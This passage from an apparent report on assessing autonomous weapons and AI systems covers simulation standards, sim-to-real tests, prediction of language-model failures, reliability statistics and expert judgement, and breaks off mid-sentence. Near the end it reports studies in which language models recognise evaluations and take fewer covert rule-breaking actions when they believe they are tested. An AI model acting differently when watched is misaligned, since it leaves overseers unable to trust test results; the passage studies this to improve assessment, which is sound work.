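Several organisations have turned these steps into formal schemes. According to GlobalSpec's description of NASA's simulation handbook, the Columbia investigation called for the agency to develop, document and operate its models better. Under the current edition of the resulting standard, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), engineers grade a simulation on scales from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. According to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, the standard has 43 mandatory requirements, and a 4 for validation means that all the simulation's outputs compare favourably with data from the real system across its full range of operation. Few simulations of autonomous weapons could reach that level, because nobody can collect data across the full range of wartime conditions. In a revision of the handbook, NASA (2026) added guidance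 on applying the standard to AI models.

Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers American nuclear weapons, has a scheme for assessing simulations called the predictive capability maturity model. William Oberkampf, Martin Pilch and Timothy Trucano published it in 2007. It grades six elements: how faithfully the simulation represents the object's shape, how faithfully it represents the physics, whether the code is free of mistakes, whether its numerical solutions are precise enough, how well it has been validated against experiments, and how well uncertainty and sensitivity have been analysed. Each element gets a level from 0, where people rely on judgement with little assessment, to 3, which suits high-consequence decisions that depend mainly on the simulation. Oberkampf and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest, average and highest levels together. This avoids much of the argument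 over whether one weak element should decide the grade, since readers can see both the weak element and how typical it is.

A high level in such a scheme shows careful work but doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. *Trustworthiness in Simulation*, from the simulation software vendor ESRD, describes the charts that accompany NASA's standard as ordinal ratings of process maturity, meaning that a 3 is better than a 2 but by no particular amount. A team could document its jamming simulator thoroughly, have outsiders review it and still find that only 27 of 40 outcomes fall inside the intervals. An assessor therefore needs both the level and the measured error.

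Under US Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61, verification establishes whether a simulation matches its developers' description, and validation establishes how accurately it represents the real world for its intended uses. Accreditation is an official's certification that the simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose, so accrediting the drone simulator for setting safety gaps does not cover using it to choose targets. Under US law, an assessment based only on computer modelling also does not count as the operational test of a major weapon.

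The meaning of "validation" varies between fields. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) uses it for checking that a software specification captures what users want. The paper points out that a learned system often has no explicit specification, because its developers chose a dataset and a training objective instead of writing down the required behaviour. Verification then has no definite standard to compare the behaviour with. Analysts can still compare predictions with observations, since this requires only that somebody make a prediction.

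In June 2026, the United Nations adopted common rules on automated driving for road vehicles. They require manufacturers to ensure that test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). The rules consist of a regulation on vehicle approval, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185, and a global technical regulation. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (August 2026) explained that the technical regulation would not be enforceable in any country until that country had written it into its own law, and expected wider implementation in 2027. François Guichard, the secretary of the UN working party behind the rules, expected entry into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. He was probably referring to the approval regulation, because Bennett Jones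 expected the technical regulation to take effect sooner, about a month after formal notification.

According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft technical regulation relied on a "safety assurance" approach rather than explicit performance metrics, and treated simulation, track tests and road tests as complementary. This lets manufacturers choose suitable methods but leaves more to the authority that judges their evidence. The European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) would let authorities run some confirmatory tests virtually, but the tests would be expected to stay within the scope and capability of the simulation tools. For example, an authority following the proposal could not confirm a car's behaviour in snow with a simulator that had not been validated for snow. More detailed guidance was still being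 prepared, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) was due before the working party in September.

### Simulators against real vehicles

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Daniel Fremont and colleagues compared how a driverless car behaved in simulation and on a real test track. They built a virtual copy of the track, which is in California, and ran the car's software through many versions of encounters such as a pedestrian crossing the road. They then repeated a selection of the safe and unsafe runs on the track with the real car and a dummy pedestrian. The track result was also unsafe for 62.5 percent of the runs that were unsafe in simulation, and also safe for 93.3 percent of those that were safe in simulation.

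More than a third of the simulator's alarms were false, which wastes engineers' time. About 7 percent of the runs that looked safe were unsafe, and errors of this kind can lead to deaths. If an assessor used the same simulator to clear 1,000 scenarios and that rate held, about 67 of them would be unsafe. The rate could well be different, because the researchers did only a few track runs and picked them for a purpose. But the study suggests that such a simulator is better for choosing which tests to run than for replacing them.

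In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Abhishek Kadian and colleagues tested whether software that does better in simulation also does better on a robot. They built a virtual replica of a laboratory from a 3D scan and ran nine navigation programs on a small wheeled robot in both. The correlation between success in simulation and success in reality was 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. It was low mainly because programs trained in the simulator had learned to exploit a fault in it. A simulated robot slid along any wall it hit, so a program could take short cuts that would leave a real robot stuck. After the researchers changed the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844.

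A fault that would be harmless in a simulator for human drivers can make one in which software learns useless, because the software tries millions of actions and tends to find any that the simulator wrongly rewards. Assessors have reason to be suspicious when developers train and validate a system in the same simulator. The higher correlation also doesn't show that the simulator predicts success rates accurately. The correlation could be 1 even if all nine programs succeeded 20 percentage points less often in reality than in the simulator. A buyer could still use the simulator to pick the best program, but an assessor who relied on it would underestimate every program's failure rate by 20 percentage points.

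### Predicting AI systems that no physical model describes

An assessor can simulate the air around a drone, but has no equations to predict which legal questions a chatbot will get wrong. Assessors usually rely instead on an average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. The average does not show which questions a model will fail, since a model that solves 80 percent of them may fail an easy one and solve a hard one.

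Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to predict whether a language model will succeed on individual questions. They wrote 18 rubrics that describe what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or attention. Most run from level 0, where the question does not need the ability, to level 5 and above. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and people checked a sample of its ratings. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. In their simplest illustration, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales is given a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure because the question demands level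 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is 2.

Some of the rubrics measure things that make a question harder or easier without changing the skill it needs, such as volume. If a model gets 97 percent of simple additions right, it will get ten in a row right only 74 percent of the time, although none of them is difficult. Another rubric measures how easily a model could guess the answer, since multiple-choice questions are easier to guess than open ones.

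The researchers trained a separate statistical predictor for each model to estimate the probability that it would answer a question correctly, given the question's ratings. They measured how well each predictor separated successes from failures using AUROC, which is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. They tested the predictors first on new questions from tasks in the training data, then on tasks left out of the training data, and finally on whole benchmarks left out of it.

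| Language model | New questions, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Average of all 15, weighted by accuracy | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The predictor with rubrics got worse as the questions became less familiar, especially for reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Two other predictors that Zhou and colleagues tested did worse still. The first, based on the words in each question, fell to 0.40 for GPT-4o on new benchmarks, which is worse than guessing. The second, a language model trained on the text of the questions, matched the rubrics on familiar tasks but averaged 0.69 on new benchmarks. Training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor, while the predictor with rubrics took four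 seconds on an ordinary processor. Assessors should therefore be aware that methods with similar accuracy in familiar conditions can differ greatly outside them.

The researchers suggest two reasons for the decline. The training questions covered only some combinations of demands, and there were too few very hard questions to make the strongest models fail often. They expect a broader set of questions to restore much of the accuracy, but they haven't shown this yet. Models have improved a good deal since o1, so the shortage of hard questions is probably worse now.

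Microsoft Research's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work after its publication in *Nature*, claims about 88 percent accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. In the 2025 version, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, which is not the share of predictions that were correct. Accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. GPT-4o answered 71 percent of all the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be 71 percent accurate. For o1, the same strategy would be 84 percent accurate.

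The predictor's average error stayed small even where it separated successes from failures poorly. Zhou and colleagues grouped the predictions by probability and compared each group's prediction with its actual share of successes. For o1 on new benchmarks, the average gap was only 1.5 percentage points, although AUROC was 0.71. An assessor could have relied on the predictor to estimate how many of 1,000 answers would be wrong, but much less to identify which ones.

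*PredictaBoard* (2025) turns the second ability into something a user can act on. It pairs a language model with a predictor that estimates the chance of success before the model sees the question. The user sets a tolerable error rate, and the benchmark measures how many questions the pair must refuse in order to stay within it. If a model errs on 200 of 1,000 questions, a perfect predictor could remove every error by refusing those 200. With a useless predictor, refusing 500 at random would still leave about 20 percent of the remaining answers wrong. A weaker model can therefore score well if its failures are easy to foresee. That seems right for many military uses, since an operator can take over when a system reliably declines the cases it would get wrong. The benchmark tests pairs on both familiar and unfamiliar data, because a predictor that works only on familiar questions would fail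 when refusal matters most.

This work does not transfer directly to a drone, because Zhou and colleagues tested only language models, not robots or systems that process images. Their scales also measure capabilities, while a risk analyst often wants to know what a system tends to do. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the study's co-authors, proposes extending the method to such tendencies. An assessor could apply the idea to a drone by rating missions for dust, clutter and jamming, then checking whether the ratings predict failures.

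### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Developers may test a language model with a few thousand requests and then release it to users who send billions, so a harmful reply that never appeared in testing may appear daily after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses this problem by giving each request an elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour. Language models generate text by random sampling, so the same request can yield a million harmless replies and then a harmful one. The model assigns a probability to every text it could produce, so developers can directly calculate the chance of a specific harmful text and learn about the risk even from requests that never caused harm in testing.

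The forecast relies on a regularity in the most dangerous requests. If p is the elicitation probability, the paper transforms it to

ψ = −log(−log p)

At high values of ψ, the logarithm of the share of requests with values above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. Developers fit this line to the worst requests in their test and extend it to a larger number of requests.

Suppose that among 1,000 test requests, 100 have an elicitation probability above 10⁻¹² and one has a probability above 10⁻⁶. Raising the threshold from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ halves the exponent and makes requests above it 100 times rarer. If the straight-line trend continues, each further halving makes them another 100 times rarer. About one request in 100,000 should then have a probability above 10⁻³, and one in 10 million should have a probability above 10⁻¹·⁵, or about 3 percent, which is far higher than any test request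 reached.

The paper reports that such forecasts predicted the emergence of several unwanted behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry, for up to 1,000 times as many requests as the researchers used to make the forecast. In the example above, this result would support the forecast for 100,000 requests but not the one for 10 million, which is 10,000 times the size of the test.

The straight line also depends on later requests being of the same kind as the test requests. Users who set out to cause harm will not send a random sample. Even without them, a separate kind of request can break the pattern. If one request in 50,000 contains a phrase that always triggers the harmful behaviour, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 2 percent chance of including that phrase. If the test misses it, the other requests contain no trace of the problem, and the line will fall well below the true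 risk. The method extends a pattern already visible in the test, so it works best for behaviour that becomes gradually more likely from one request to the next.

### Accurate on average, wrong when it matters

A model can be accurate on average and wrong in the rare cases that cause harm. Suppose the simulator of drift under jamming now passes a test of 1,000 flights, with exactly 900 outcomes inside its 90 percent intervals. The overall coverage is exactly right, but it is 96 percent in calm air (864 of 900 flights) and 36 percent in strong gusts (36 of 100). The intervals are slightly too wide in calm air, when the drone is safe, and far too narrow in gusts, when it may drift over the houses.

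Average scores are not very sensitive to rare disasters. If a drone crashes into a building once in 1,000 flights, a model that gives every flight a crash probability of zero has a Brier score of 0.001. A model that gives every flight the correct probability of 0.001 has a score of 0.000999. The scores are almost the same, although only the second model allows for a crash. A logarithmic score would clearly separate the models, but only after a crash, when it would give an infinite penalty to the model that assigned the crash zero probability.

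Teams often collect test data where it is easy and safe to do so, and their estimates are then likely to overstate real performance. Kroll and Berzins object more generally that real performance is "necessarily lower" than test estimates, because datasets are finite while the physical world presents an unbounded range of events. That claim is too strong, because testers who deliberately choose hard cases can underestimate performance.

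Assessors can answer part of the objection by setting a separate accuracy requirement for each dangerous condition. With a requirement for strong gusts, the simulator above fails at once. The difficulty is that dangerous conditions are often rare, so ordinary trials contain few of them. Assessors can get around this by testing them more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. If dust at dusk occurs on one flight in 1,000, then 1,000 ordinary flights will include about one. A team could instead simulate 500 flights in dust at dusk and find 50 crashes. The contribution to the overall crash rate is

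0.001 × 50/500 = 0.0001

or one crash in 10,000 flights. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues showed in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) that software can find such conditions by itself. Their program learned where weaker versions of a simulated driver failed, then concentrated on similar situations for the finished version. It found failures and estimated their rate in minutes or hours rather than days. The answer still depends on the simulator being right about those situations, which are the ones with the fewest real observations to check it against.

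Engineers can also limit what the system can do, so that safety depends on fewer predictions. Kroll and Berzins discuss proofs that any behaviour within stated bounds will be safe, whatever the software has learned. They warn that these proofs still depend on assumptions that are hard to validate. In the jamming example, the force might add a device that cuts the drone's engine once it is 150 metres off course. The assessors would no longer have to predict every gust, but they would have to check how the device determines the drone's position. If it relies on satellite navigation, the jamming that makes the drone drift will also disable the cut-off.

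## What test data and assumptions can support

If a system completes a series of trials without a failure, assessors can put an upper limit on how often it will fail in similar conditions. For any other conditions, they have to rely on assumptions. For example, flights over a test range are evidence of how a system will perform over a battlefield only if assessors assume that the differences between the two don't matter.

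### What a run without failures shows

Assume that a drone fails with the same probability p in every trial, and that the trials are independent, so one result does not affect the next. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely such a run becomes. To get a 95 percent upper bound, assessors find the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

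(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability is about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. To claim 95 percent reliability at the same confidence, a force needs 59 successful firings in a row, because 0.95^58 is 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold, and 0.95^59 is 0.048.

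"95 percent confidence" means that a weapon with a failure rate above 5 percent would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing. It does not mean that the weapon has a 95 percent probability of being reliable. The test would also reject nearly half of weapons that fail only 1 percent of the time, because such a weapon has about a 55 percent chance of completing 59 firings without a failure. A force can reject fewer good weapons by deciding in advance to allow one failure, but it then needs 93 firings.

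Developers can also pass a test by repeating it enough times. A weapon that fails 5 percent of the time has about a 4.8 percent chance of completing a series of 59 firings without a failure, but if the developer runs ten series, the chance that at least one has no failures is about 39 percent. Assessors therefore need the results of every series, including any that the developer abandoned.

The bound depends on independence as much as on the number of trials. A team might fly 400 trials without a failure in eight days, when the drone's success depends mainly on the day's weather. If every flight on a given day would have the same result, the team has really run eight trials, and the upper bound is 31 percent instead of 0.75 percent. Most test programmes probably fall between these two extremes, and the number of flights alone isn't enough to tell where.

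### Deaths and injuries on the road

Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), treating each mile as a trial. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, developers would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

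Estimating the death rate, rather than putting a limit on it, takes far longer. The precision depends on the number of events observed, x:

relative error ≈ 1.96/√x

Estimating the cars' fatality rate to within 20 percent requires observing about 96 deaths. If the cars had the same fatality rate as human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate the cars' safety before developers released them.

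Fleets have since grown much larger. In September 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reported more than 270 million driverless miles through the end of June. Quartz (2026) reported over 220 million through March, so the fleet was adding roughly 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace it would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months.

Even without any deaths, 270 million miles would be slightly too few to show with 95 percent confidence that Waymo's death rate is below the 2013 human rate. At the human rate, about 2.9 deaths would be expected over that distance, and the chance of none would be 5.3 percent. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo's announcement doesn't include a count of deaths.

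Injuries are more common than deaths, so the evidence about them is stronger. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,026. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 185 crashes are enough to estimate the rate to within about 14 percent, which is small compared with the reported reduction. Waymo also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, though that figure is presumably based on many fewer crashes.

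Chance is thus a poor explanation for the difference in injuries, but the comparison could still be unfair. Waymo's benchmark is the human crash rate on surface streets, so the result depends on whether that rate describes the same streets and traffic. Quartz reports that the research has been peer reviewed, and that analysts have objected that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 1.09 covers all American roads. Using Waymo's record to judge the cars on country roads in winter requires further evidence or an assumption.

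A taxi company gathers data over millions of miles in the conditions in which it uses its cars. Militaries rarely have comparable records for their weapons, because in peacetime they can only gather data from exercises and trials.

### Failure rates too low to test

A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

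Testing cannot demonstrate failure rates this low. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, also 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, a tester would wait 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

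Developers who fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement may still need far too long to reach the reliability target. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. Flight software handles about ten inputs a second, so the target for a ten-hour mission allows a failure probability of only 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the program would reach this level after 23 fixes. But the remaining faults appear less and less often, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

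Littlewood and Strigini describe the same diminishing returns in tests of a real command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time rose almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They add that most extrapolation methods assume every fix works, but a fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be than the old one.

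They also worked out what a clean run should mean to someone who starts without any relevant knowledge. If software has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only a 9 percent chance of running another 10,000. An assessor would need to observe a billion failure-free hours before expecting an even chance of another billion.

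Any greater confidence has to come from somewhere else, such as the developers' record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method of building software has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still an 8 percent chance that the next product falls short. The calculation also assumes that the next product is of the same sort as the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure that similarity.

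Extremely reliable software may still exist. Bell's telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, but the evidence came from many copies used over a long time. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

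Systems that receive inputs infrequently are a partial exception. If a system receives one input a day in use, and testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's million years of testing would take about 16 months. A program that advises on one target a day might therefore be easier to test than flight controls. Testers would still need realistic inputs and a way to check each answer, and checking often takes longer than running the software.

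Many decisions about drones don't require such low failure rates. If a commander can accept one failure in 100 missions, about 300 trials without a failure are enough. A limit of one in 1,000 requires about 3,000. Testing becomes difficult when a failure could kill many people, or when the force plans so many missions that even a low failure rate would produce frequent accidents.

### Using knowledge from before the test

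Assessors usually have some relevant knowledge before testing begins. They may have inspected the design, run simulations or seen similar systems in use. Bayesian methods combine such knowledge with test results, but they normally require a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing. Assessors usually can't justify a prior in that much detail, and when a test produces few or no failures, the details strongly affect the result.

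*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a partial belief instead of a full prior. An example is 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal. Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

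For a run without failures, the worst case is fairly simple. It treats the assessor's confidence, θ, as confidence in a failure rate exactly at the goal, ε, which is the worst rate the statement allows. It places the remaining doubt just above the claimed limit, p, because a rate that is slightly too high is the hardest to tell apart from an acceptable one. After n clean trials, the assessor can be at least this confident that the rate is within the limit:

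θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose a commander requires a failure rate of at most 5 percent, and engineers are 90 percent confident that the drone fails in at most 1 percent of missions. After 19 trials without a failure, the formula gives 95 percent confidence that the drone meets the requirement. If the engineers are only 50 percent confident, it takes 72 such trials, and if they are 10 percent confident, 125. The simple bound takes 59, although its "confidence" means something different.

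Zhao and colleagues set the goal for cars at 100 times fewer deaths per mile than human drivers cause. An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident that a car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to claim that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, while one who starts out 10 percent confident needs 476 million. The advantage of higher initial confidence disappears once people die. After 43 deaths, claiming a death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers takes about 5 billion miles under the standard calculation and, even for an assessor who started out 90 percent confident, about 79 billion under the conservative method.

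Fewer trials are needed only because of the prior belief, so that belief needs its own evidence. If the drone's engineers had grounds for only 50 percent confidence but claimed 90, the 19 trials would guarantee 69 percent confidence instead of 95. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be safe. They also find simple safety devices without machine learning promising, such as one that brings a car to a stop, because engineers can check them by established methods.

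*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says the method could reduce the testing of cars to a feasible amount if confidence is already fairly high. This condition seems to limit its use for new kinds of weapon, which have few similar systems to learn from. The method also cannot support a claim stronger than the goal, however many trials pass without failure, because the assessor stated no belief about lower failure rates.

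A calculation is conservative only relative to the evidence that goes into it, so incomplete records can make the result too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show this in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, using the example of a monitor in a driverless car that can intervene when it shouldn't or fail to intervene when it should. After a long run without mistakes, the monitor makes one. If the assessors treat it only as a failure, they can regain 95 percent confidence after enough further correct decisions. If they take the type of mistake into account, they may need about 1,000 times as many, or may never regain that confidence.

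Given what the assessors already know, an acceptable monitor might almost never make a particular type of mistake. A single mistake of that type then counts heavily against the monitor. In a drone's records, an entry such as "engagement failed" could refer to either a missed tank or an attack on a bus.

### When the trials differ from use

Terrain gives the simplest example of a test that doesn't represent use. Suppose a drone has flown 300 clean trials over open ground, and the force expects 20 percent of its missions to be over forest. The trials support a bound of 1 percent for open ground and say nothing about forest, where the drone could fail every time. From the data alone, the bound for all missions is

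0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.208

or about 21 percent. Another thousand trials over open ground would barely change this. The team could either fly over forest or give a reason to believe that trees don't matter, for instance because the drone navigates by radar from high above them.

Jamming is harder to account for because the opponent decides how often it happens. A force can estimate from maps how much forest its routes cross, but it can't estimate how many jammers will be switched on next month. Testers can add jamming to the trials, but the results apply only to the power and frequencies they used.

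The 3/n bound does not apply when testers are trying to deceive the drone. A force might pay a team to spend a week trying to fool it with decoys. The team uses what it learns from each attempt to choose the next, so 59 failed attempts are not 59 independent trials. The assessors still learn something about how much effort a successful decoy takes, although a real opponent may have months.

Failure-free trials can become less reassuring as they accumulate. Salako and Muhammad calculated how confident assessors can be, in the worst case, when they doubt that the trials are independent. This confidence rises at first with the number of successes but eventually falls, because a very long run without failures could mean that conditions have stayed easy. The main results apply only between major software updates or changes in the environment.

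Zhao and colleagues estimated how much new testing an update requires. In their example, the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor wants to claim the new version is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is certain the new version is no worse than the old one needs no further miles. One who is 99 percent sure needs about 19 million more, and one who is 80 percent sure about 170 million.

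The 80 percent case takes more miles than the old version needed in the first place because the assessor had good reason to believe that the old version met its goal, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. If engineers can justify 90 percent confidence in the new version directly, they may do better to assess it from scratch. The same calculation works for moving a car to another city, and roughly for moving a drone to another theatre of war.

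AI models pose a further problem because they may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Needham and colleagues measured this recognition in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, reached an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing, and people reached 0.92. Newer models may well have narrowed the gap.

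Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they believed they were being tested than when they did not.

Suppose a model never breaks its rules in a test that it recognises, and it recognises 90 percent of tests. Out of 300 clean tests, only about 30 are then evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper bound on its rate of rule-breaking there rises from 1 to about 10 percent. If the model recognises every test, the results don't limit that rate at all. Assessors can build tests from records of real tasks and check whether the model can tell the tests from the real tasks. If it can't, the clean results are stronger evidence, although the check relies on the model answering honestly and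 to the best of its ability.

### Checking an assumption about a drone's radio link

When testing has gone as far as it can, assessors should examine the remaining assumptions one at a time. *Strengthening quantitative risk assessments by systematic treatment of uncertain assumptions* (Berner and Flage, 2016) applies a method for this to a lifting operation in the oil and gas industry. Assessors using the method consider what they believe about deviations from an assumption, how sensitive the estimated risk is to those deviations, and how strong the knowledge behind these judgements is. Berner and Flage found that the method gave systematic guidance after they made some adjustments to it.

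The same questions can be put to the assumption that a drone's radio link will hold, so that an operator can abort an attack. As in the earlier example of a supervised trial, let the drone pick a wrong target with probability 0.05, and let the operator fail to stop it with probability 0.1 while the link works. If the link is down, nobody can stop it. With L as the probability that the link is down at the critical moment,

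P(harm) = 0.05 × [(1 − L) × 0.1 + L]

If the link is perfect, the risk is 0.005. If the commander accepts a risk of at most 0.01, that assumption can fail in up to about 11 percent of engagements before the decision changes.

The assessors next have to judge how far the link could fall short and how likely that is. They might consider three levels of jamming:

| Jamming | Assessors' probability | Link down | Probability of harm |
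|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 70 percent | 2 percent of engagements | 0.0059 |
| Moderate | 25 percent | 20 percent of engagements | 0.014 |
| Heavy | 5 percent | 90 percent of engagements | 0.0455 |

The average risk, weighted by the assessors' probabilities, is 0.0099, just below the limit. But there is a 30 percent chance that the true level of jamming puts the risk above the limit. If the probability of heavy jamming rises from 5 to 10 percent, and that of little jamming falls from 70 to 65 percent, the average rises to about 0.012 and the decision changes.

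The quality of the knowledge behind each number matters. If the link held in all 59 trial flights, the team can claim that it fails less than 5 percent of the time over the test range. But the trials contain no information about the opponent's jammers, so the assumed 5 percent chance of heavy jamming is a guess, or at best an intelligence estimate. The assessors should grade this assumption as weak, and they can tell the commander that the decision depends on it.

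They should also check whether a failed link would make anything else worse. If jamming affects the drone's navigation too, it might pick a wrong target 20 percent of the time while jammed. With the link down in 10 percent of engagements, the probability of harm is

0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0245

This is well above the limit, although the link fails less often than the 11 percent that seemed tolerable.

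The force may be able to remove the need for the assumption by programming the drone to attack only while it has contact with the operator. Jamming would then make the mission fail instead of endangering civilians, as long as the drone reliably detects the loss of contact. Engineers can test that detection on the ground with any jammer, which is much easier than predicting what the opponent will do.

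### Looking for assumptions nobody wrote down

Assessors can examine only the assumptions they know about. In *A new framework to identify and assess hidden assumptions*, Langdalen, Abrahamsen and Abrahamsen (2020) warn that hidden assumptions may create false confidence in an assessment and its recommendations, and that this danger grows with the complexity of the situation. They propose using a systems approach to search for such assumptions.

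An assessor could apply this idea to the drone by following an abort through every part of the system. The camera has to show the target, the link has to carry the video, and the operator has to notice the mistake and send a command that the drone receives and obeys in time. At each step, the assessor asks what would happen if the signal were missing, late or false. The video might freeze on its last frame without a warning. The operator might be watching four drones at once. Someone else might be able to send commands that the drone accepts.

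Delay could defeat the safeguard even if the link never fails. Suppose the video takes one second to arrive, the operator needs four seconds to react, and the command takes another second to reach the drone. If the drone fires five seconds after choosing a target, every abort arrives a second too late. The probability of harm is then 0.05, ten times the 0.005 in the assessment. A team that recorded only whether the link stayed up would have 59 successful flights and no sign of the problem. Once someone notices the assumption that aborts arrive in time, the team can test it by measuring how long an abort takes from the moment the drone chooses a target.

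## What expert agreement shows

Flage and Aven's fourth criterion allows a strong grade only if experts broadly agree. The idea is that people who know how something works tend to arrive at the same answer. Cooke and Goossens (2008) point out in *TU Delft expert judgment data base* that any physicist would give the same figure for the speed of light. Conversely, if one engineer thinks a drone picks a wrong target in 2 percent of engagements and another thinks 30 percent, at least one of them is far from the true rate.

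Experts can agree because they have made the same mistake. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, give the example of a metre rule that is really 99 centimetres long. Its readings are consistent but wrong, so five engineers who used it would agree on the wrong length. Assessors therefore need to know how the experts came to agree.

### When agreement is evidence

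Experts learn to judge probabilities well when they make many similar judgements and see how each one turned out. Wright and colleagues' best example is weather forecasting. Forecasters at the US National Weather Service have plenty of data, practise putting numbers on their uncertainty, and get detailed feedback. For some kinds of weather, their forecasts were more accurate than the statistical methods available at the time. When several forecasters with such records agree about tomorrow's rain, there is good reason to believe them.

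Experience alone isn't enough to make someone well calibrated, which means, for example, that the events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but in one study they were no better calibrated than other people when they judged how often certain hands occur. The researchers suggested that the dealers had no motive to pay attention.

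Feedback can also mislead. A waiter who gives poor service to customers who look stingy will get small tips from them, and may conclude that he judged them correctly. Similarly, if experts advise against flying a drone over towns and the force takes their advice, nobody finds out whether the drone would have failed there.

Engineers who test drones learn within minutes whether a drone held its course, but they rarely learn whether it can tell fighters from civilians in a real war. Agreement among a panel of these engineers may therefore be good evidence about a drone's navigation but poor evidence about its ability to identify targets.

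### How shared evidence shrinks a panel

Suppose ten experts estimate a drone's failure rate, and their errors all have the same variance, σ². If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has an error variance of σ²/10. If each pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance of the average for n experts is

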